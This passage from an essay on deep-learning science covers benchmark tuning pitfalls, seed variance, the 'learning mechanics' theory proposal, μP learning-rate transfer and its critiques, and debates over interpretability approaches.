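| 0.1 | 92.4% | 90.6% |

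A researcher who tries all three rates for the new method but leaves the baseline at its default will report that the new method wins, 91.8 to 90.1 per cent. The baseline wins 92.4 to 91.8 if both methods are tuned equally, and it also wins if both use the default. Drummond wrote in 2006 that unequal tuning was typical of published experiments. *Show Your Work* (2019) reports that several later investigations found supposedly superior methods to be no clear improvement on their rivals or even on baselines.

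A dispute about training methods shows a subtler form of the problem. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Ashia Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) compared adaptive methods such as Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The adaptive methods did worse on new data, often by a large margin, even when they did better on the training data. The paper also describes a simple classification problem that SGD solved perfectly while adaptive methods did barely better than guessing. Recht, who had helped start the alchemy debate, co-wrote the paper.

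Later experiments reversed the ranking by tuning settings that most people leave alone. With this tuning, popular adaptive methods never did worse than gradient descent or momentum. Mathematically, Adam should be able to match momentum with enough tuning. It divides each step by a number that tracks the size of recent gradients, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the experimenter makes this constant very large, it outweighs the gradients, and Adam divides every step by nearly the same number. It then behaves like momentum with a different learning rate. The 2017 result was about adaptive methods with their usual settings, and was too broad as a claim about adaptive methods in general.

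Equal tuning doesn't always give a single ranking either, because the ranking can depend on how many settings are tried. Suppose method A has an average accuracy of 90 per cent over randomly chosen settings, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and method B has an average of 89 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the accuracies follow bell curves and a researcher tries one setting for each method, A will be 1 point ahead on average. If the researcher tries 20 settings for each and keeps the best, the expected results are about 91.9 per cent for A and 92.7 per cent for B. B overtakes A at about four tries. *Show Your Work* therefore recommends reporting the expected best result for each tuning budget, which replaces a claim about which method is better with a measured relation between tuning budget and performance.

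Even with fixed settings, results vary with the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Suppose two methods are equally good and their accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a researcher runs each method once, one will appear at least 1 point better 48 per cent of the time. With ten runs each, the averages will differ by at least that much only 2.5 per cent of the time. For the largest models, even a second run may be too expensive.

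Nguyen distinguishes between getting similar results from a repeated experiment and reaching the same conclusion after changing the setup. Shared code and data make experiments easier to repeat than in many other sciences, but different implementations of the same algorithm can still perform quite differently. Conclusions about which method is best often change with the setup.

Researchers have measured how often particular kinds of claim hold. For example, Lourie, Hu and Cho found a straight-line relation between loss and task performance in only a minority of cases. Each such figure covers only one kind of claim, so it doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field.

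### What competition rewards

Running more seeds and tuning every baseline takes time and compute, and it can make a new method look less impressive. Whether researchers do it depends partly on what their field rewards, and for many years that has been better benchmark scores.

There is a good case for that system, since nobody has to rely on the inventor's opinion of a new method. As Nguyen explains, a benchmark also gives researchers an explicit target, and they can keep the techniques that raise the score and drop the rest without agreeing on why they work. Neural networks benefited from this. LeCun recalled how long the lack of theory had held them back, but in 2012 a network called AlexNet won a competition based on ImageNet by a wide margin, and most researchers in computer vision soon adopted the approach. If the field had insisted on an explanation first, it might still not have adopted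 them. But compute and data also grew enormously in those years, so we can't tell from history alone how much of the progress was due to competition.

A better score shows that a system has improved, but not which change improved it. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, argues that researchers learn little when they change several things at once and some of the changes cancel out. He also describes a "complexity premium", where reviewers tend to treat huge models and elaborate theory as signs of depth, so a small experiment that isolates one cause looks minor. This favours large laboratories and discourages the experiments that could establish a law.

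Competition also draws attention away from whatever the score leaves out. Drummond says that in the early days of machine learning, researchers considered it very important that people could understand a program's classifications. Interest in this declined, he thinks partly because nobody knew how to measure it.

Diaz-Rodriguez would like researchers to start with an idea about how networks learn, derive an observable pattern it predicts in real networks, and design an experiment to look for it. One of his examples comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training follows a simple linear approximation. If the idea carries over to real networks, their predictions should match the approximation early in training, more closely in wider networks and less closely as the network's features change. Researchers tested this on standard image networks and found the early match. The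 experiment didn't need a record score, and a negative result would also have been informative.

He advises authors to name at least one situation in which they expect their idea to fail, and asks reviewers not to reject a paper mainly because it lacks a new record. These habits would help anyone trying to establish where a law holds. But his standard for a successful prediction is rather loose, since he accepts rough patterns, such as a quantity that usually increases, and allows exceptions. Many ideas could predict the same increase, but few would predict that the sharpness levels off at exactly 2 divided by the learning rate.

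Nguyen raises a different concern, that testing in AI takes the place of understanding, whereas in aeronautics theory already constrains how a design can behave before engineers test it. Scaling has made this easier to accept, because laboratories could keep improving their models by adding data and compute without explaining them. Biderman and colleagues discuss another reason for not seeking explanations, the view that AI systems will do the research themselves and people needn't understand the results as long as the models improve. They reply that this would speed up the production of models whose failures nobody could foresee.

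However, competition doesn't always hinder the search for laws. The Chinchilla paper, which Diaz-Rodriguez lists as an example of benchmark-driven engineering, is also the source of the scaling formula most researchers now use. A company about to spend a very large sum on one training run has a strong reason to pay for hundreds of smaller ones first if they show how to divide the budget. A law connecting the share of women in training pictures with the share in generated ones would probably save much less money, so research on it may depend more on what reviewers and funders will support.

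## Whether the laws will join into a theory

Boyle's law became part of a theory after scientists combined it with other gas laws and derived them all from the motion of molecules. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues predicted that the laws of neural networks would similarly combine into a theory. They called it "learning mechanics" because gradients move a network's parameters much as forces move objects in mechanics.

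Fourteen researchers wrote the paper, and they work on parts of this theory themselves. They include Jeremy Cohen, who led the 2021 experiments on the edge of stability. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, Kunin said they had picked the approaches they found most promising and had not tried to review the whole field. The paper therefore collects successes and gives little idea of how many similar attempts failed.

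### Five lines of evidence

The evidence comes from five kinds of research:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks often become easier to describe when their width or depth is infinite.
- A few aggregate quantities follow simple laws, such as scaling laws, the edge of stability and neural collapse.
- Theorists can work out what some hyperparameters do separately from the rest of training.
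- Networks with different architectures and data often behave alike.

Theorists can solve the training of a small network whose output is its input multiplied by two weights, a and b. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if both start close to zero, they hardly change at first and then grow faster and faster. The loss therefore stays flat for a while before it drops. Larger networks without nonlinear units learn several patterns in this way, the strongest first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. The solvable case suggests why, though it leaves out the nonlinear units that make networks useful.

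Infinite networks are easier to study than finite ones because differences between individual neurons average out. Many theorists think that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, as the grid in a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. Refuting it would require showing that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

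Some of these lines of research already connect. Networks simplified until their output depends linearly on their parameters also show double descent and power-law scaling, and the theory of infinitely wide networks led to a rule for setting learning rates. Other connections are missing. For example, nobody knows how the limit on sharpness affects the features a network learns. Simon told Imbue that he sees the current results as pockets of order, which he hopes researchers will widen and link within about ten years.

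### What the theory would have to do

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Only "intuitive" directly concerns human understanding. It means simple insights should come before technical complexity.

Three of the other requirements help people indirectly. A fundamental theory starts from the rules of training. Rowan and Doostan similarly require that someone be able to derive an interpretable model from basic principles. A comprehensive theory covers training, internal representations and final weights together, but omits some details because a theory that included them all would be too large to be useful. A humble theory includes the range of conditions under which it is valid.

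A theory can be mathematical and predictive without helping anyone understand networks. The neural network that forecasts benchmark scores, for example, is predictive, but nobody can use it to reason about networks. The list also doesn't require the theory's quantities to mean anything to people who don't train networks. A perfect theory of sharpness could satisfy specialists and still not help a hospital choose a diagnostic system.

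The requirement to be useful includes reducing the trial and error in choosing hyperparameters. Theorists have made the most practical progress on this goal.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A developer can't try twenty learning rates on a model that takes months to train, and copying the best rate from a small model often fails when the networks are set up in the usual way. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used a very simple network to show why.

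The network has one input, one output and n units between them, with nothing nonlinear. Unit i multiplies the input by a weight uᵢ, and the output layer multiplies the result by another weight vᵢ. For an input of 1, the output is

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

Under the usual scaling, the u's and v's start as random numbers, the u's of typical size 1 and the v's of typical size 1/√n. About half the products are positive and half negative, so they largely cancel, and the output has typical size 1 at any width.

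One step of gradient descent adds rθuᵢ to each vᵢ and rθvᵢ to each uᵢ, where r is the learning rate and θ depends on the network's error. The new output therefore includes the term

rθ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

Squares are never negative, so the terms don't cancel and the sum in brackets is about n. A step that changes the output by 1 in a network with 100 units will change it by about 100 in a network with 10,000.

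Dividing the learning rate by the width solves this problem, but in a wide network the input layer's weights, the u's, then hardly change while the output layer keeps learning. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, adjusts the starting weights and learning rates of individual layers so that both keep learning. In this example, the v's start with a typical size of 1/n and have a learning rate of r/n, while the u's have a learning rate of r × n. Each layer then contributes about rθ to the change in the output, whatever the width. The table shows the first step when θ is 1.

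| Scaling | Width | Change in output | Typical change in each u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, r = 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Usual, r = 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Usual, r = 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| μP, r = 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| μP, r = 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The exact factors depend on the training method. With Adam, an experimenter who doubles the width halves the learning rate for the hidden and output weights and leaves it unchanged for the input weights. Transformers also need a change to their formula for comparing tokens. The experimenter still has to find r by trial and error, but can do so on a small network and reuse the value on a large one.

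Simon compares this to testing a scale model of a bridge. A bridge twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much, but its beams have only four times the cross-sectional area, so the full-size bridge may collapse even if the model stands. Engineers can still learn from the model if they know how each quantity changes with size.

### What the transfer experiments showed

Yang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192 under the usual scaling. With μP, the best rate for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192.

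They then tested the method on language. For a translation model with 40 million parameters, the same compute allowed either five trials on the model itself or 64 trials on a version with a quarter of the width. The median translation score was 35.33 with the settings from the small model and 35.00 with direct tuning. When they copied settings under the usual scaling, training diverged. Training also diverged under the usual scaling for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. Settings transferred to it under μP from a model with 13 million parameters gave a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. The failures under the usual scaling are the clearest evidence that μP matters, since the researchers copied settings from a small model under both scalings.

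The largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues chose its settings by tuning a model with 40 million parameters, and this search took 7 per cent as much compute as the main run. With the transferred settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model they trained with GPT-3's original settings. They later discovered that the comparison model used a different form of attention by mistake. They had also trained the model with transferred settings at higher numerical precision, because training kept diverging at lower precision. The experiment therefore shows that transferred settings can work at this size, but not that they caused the improvement.

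Some settings don't transfer. Yang and colleagues excluded settings such as weight decay because the right amount of regularization depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The best size for the starting weights did not carry over well to deeper networks. The theory covers changes in width, while the evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time is only experimental. Still, the result is close to a law, because the best learning rate has a clear meaning and can be measured by a clear procedure, and the claim is that it stays nearly constant once each layer is scaled correctly.

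### Why it works so well

The infinite-width theory implies that the best learning rate converges as networks get wider, but not how quickly. Transferring the learning rate from a small network to a large one is useful only if the small network is wide enough for its best learning rate to have converged and its loss still improves with width. If the loss had converged too, there would be no point in training the large network. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle and left it for later work.

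*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant in deep networks without nonlinear units. This is only part of the answer, because a rate that settled very slowly would be of little use.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) works out how quickly the best learning rate must settle as width grows for transfer to beat tuning the final model directly. Near its lowest point, a smooth curve looks like a parabola, so a small error in the learning rate raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error. If the best loss and the best learning rate at width n both differ from their infinite-width values by amounts proportional to 1/n, making the small network ten times as wide reduces the gap in loss tenfold, but reduces the extra loss from using its learning rate on the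 final model a hundredfold. If the best learning rate approached its limit only as 1/√n, both would fall tenfold, and transfer would have no lasting advantage over direct tuning.

They also found that μP doesn't guarantee fast transfer. In one artificial task, the learning rate that was best at widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks, and tests on only the smaller networks would not have revealed the problem.

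Ghosh and colleagues suspect that fast transfer depends on how training reduces the loss. In their experiments on transformers, most of the reduction came from movement in a few dominant directions, and this part was nearly the same at every width. Wider networks did better because of movement in the remaining directions. If the dominant directions largely determine the best learning rate, the rate can settle long before the loss does as width grows. The pattern was much weaker with Muon, a newer training method that spreads the reduction over many directions. The explanation is still a conjecture, but researchers can test it by checking whether transfer is less reliable where the dominant part changes with width.

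Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious problem in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. The calculation behind μP assumes that the effects of an update add up across units, as the squares did in the example, while the effects of the existing weights largely cancel. If so, the same relative change in the weights has a larger effect in a wider network. When Kosson and colleagues measured this in language models, it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, the same relative change had about the same effect at every width, so there was no longer any reason to make smaller changes in wide networks.

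Learning rates still transferred well if the developers used the right kind of weight decay. Late in training, the relative size of the updates is proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and the weight decay setting. When a network is made 16 times as wide, μP divides the learning rate by 16. The relative updates then become four times smaller if the weight decay setting stays the same, and transfer is poor. Raising the setting 16-fold keeps the relative updates the same and gives good transfer, so good transfer requires weight decay to cancel the scaling that μP prescribes.

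According to Kosson and colleagues, the main practical benefit of μP is that it keeps the learning rate low at the start of training. They largely reproduced this benefit by making the usual initial increase in the learning rate more gradual. The empirical rule still holds, but its original explanation seems to apply only to the beginning of a run. This matters to engineers because those who relied on the original theory had no reason to change the weight decay when they changed the width.

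### Physics, biology and psychology

Even with a correct theory of learning rates, we would not know what a chatbot believes or whether it will lie. Simon and colleagues accept this and propose dividing the work among three fields. Learning mechanics would be the physics of neural networks, mechanistic interpretability their biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals their psychology. On this view, the edge of stability belongs to physics, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to biology, and a time horizon to psychology.

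The levels are separate because human meanings are hard to express in mathematics. To illustrate this, Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write a function that tells dogs from cats using only pixel values. Simon told Imbue that it is very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain without atomic physics why neurons fire.

The adding network shows how two levels can work together. Interpretability researchers discovered that it placed numbers on circles. Kunin says that he and Simon later proved, within a simplified account of training, why networks would develop such wave-like features on this kind of task. The discovery gave the theorists a precise result to explain, and their proof gave a reason to expect circles in other networks too.

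Theorists could also test what interpretability researchers usually assume, such as that each feature is a single direction or that a mechanism is confined to a small part of the network. The first assumption sometimes fails, as the circle for the days of the week shows, and a theory of training might predict when. Kunin is working on tasks where the right features are already known, hoping that what he learns will carry over to tasks where they are not.

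Comparison with natural science suggests that the laws may never form a single chain of derivations. Biologists use physics constantly, and no cell violates it, but nobody derived the structure of a cell from the laws of motion. A theory of networks could succeed in the same way if its levels are consistent and findings at one level sometimes explain findings at another, even if people still have to discover most facts about behaviour by testing models.

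### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that capable researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that modern networks are new, experiments on them are now quick and plentiful, many more people work on the problem, and major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop. Their reply is a good reason not to treat past failure as strong evidence, but it doesn't show that the present approach will succeed. They also list ten open questions that they expect the theory to answer within ten years, which makes their optimism testable. One is whether anyone can predict scaling exponents in advance. If nobody can by 2036, the objection will be much stronger.

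Others object that theorists study systems far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models will take a long time, but say that theories of small pieces are already useful. They cite hyperparameter transfer, new training methods, and ways to estimate how much individual training examples influenced a model. Nguyen, who did not co-write their paper, also considers the theory of very wide networks useful. This is a good defence of the work's usefulness. But Kosson and colleagues found through measurements that a method derived from a simplified theory can work in large models partly for other reasons, so its success is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears.

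Critics also say that low-level laws miss what people care about, which is how a model behaves. Defenders reply that the study of models divides into a physics, a biology and a psychology, each covering a different level. This justifies studying the lower levels, but most of the objection stands, because someone worried about a model's goals will have to rely mainly on the biology and psychology. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will give those two sciences better concepts, as the discovery of atoms did for chemistry and medicine, but they have few examples so far.

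They tell those who want a theory of data instead that the field needs both. This is right, but it makes their own goal more distant. Simon told Imbue that the real complexity may be in the data. He would like to remove every hyperparameter by taking one limit after another, leaving a model so simple that only the effect of the data remains. Even with such a model, researchers would have to fit the constants in many laws by experiment until someone can measure the relevant structure in a dataset.

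The last objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people understand them. Simon and colleagues give three answers: theory is already useful, breakthroughs are more likely to come from experts working with AI than from AI working alone, and people will need a theory they can follow if they are to oversee AI systems. The second answer is a forecast that could be wrong, but the third would hold even if it were. If an AI system produced a correct theory that no human could follow, people would have to trust the system's account of itself, which oversight should avoid. For safety, then, the most important of the seven requirements is that the theory be intuitive, although a purely technical project could do without this.

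### The case for starting at the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for mechanisms is a mistake because neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore think researchers should begin with a network's large-scale properties.

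One of their arguments is that any explanation short enough for people to hold in mind has to leave something out. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could replace a file a billion times as large, nobody would have needed such a large model. They expect the explanation to omit the unusual cases where dangerous failures often occur.

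They also point to the record of interpretability research. Some maps meant to show which image regions were behind a network's decision hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the Chinchilla model that handled one task, but its account became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

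This record is good reason not to expect a complete account of a large model soon. The general argument about complexity is less convincing, because living organisms are complex too and biologists have found many of their mechanisms. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the opposite conclusion from complexity. They think that explaining a network piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, so researchers should copy the coordinated strategies life scientists use to discover how the parts of an organism function together. They also think safety requires this kind of understanding.

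Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many units that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They note that removing entire layers often changes a model's behavior very little, which suggests that the overall organization matters more than any single part. But representation engineering also requires researchers to decide what a pattern represents, so it doesn't avoid the problem of defining features.

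Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is much less damaging to learning mechanics than to mechanistic interpretability. They quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to look for general rules at the level where the most stays the same, and the discoverers of scaling laws and the edge of stability did roughly that. Their argument about file sizes doesn't apply to such laws, because a law doesn't have to replace the whole model. Weather forecasting combines the two approaches, since its equations for air flow describe large-scale quantities but rest on the physics of matter and motion.

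The point about unusual cases does apply to aggregate laws. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in a million. Correcting that answer would change the average loss far too little for any scaling law to predict, so a laboratory could forecast the loss perfectly and still not know about the dangerous answer.
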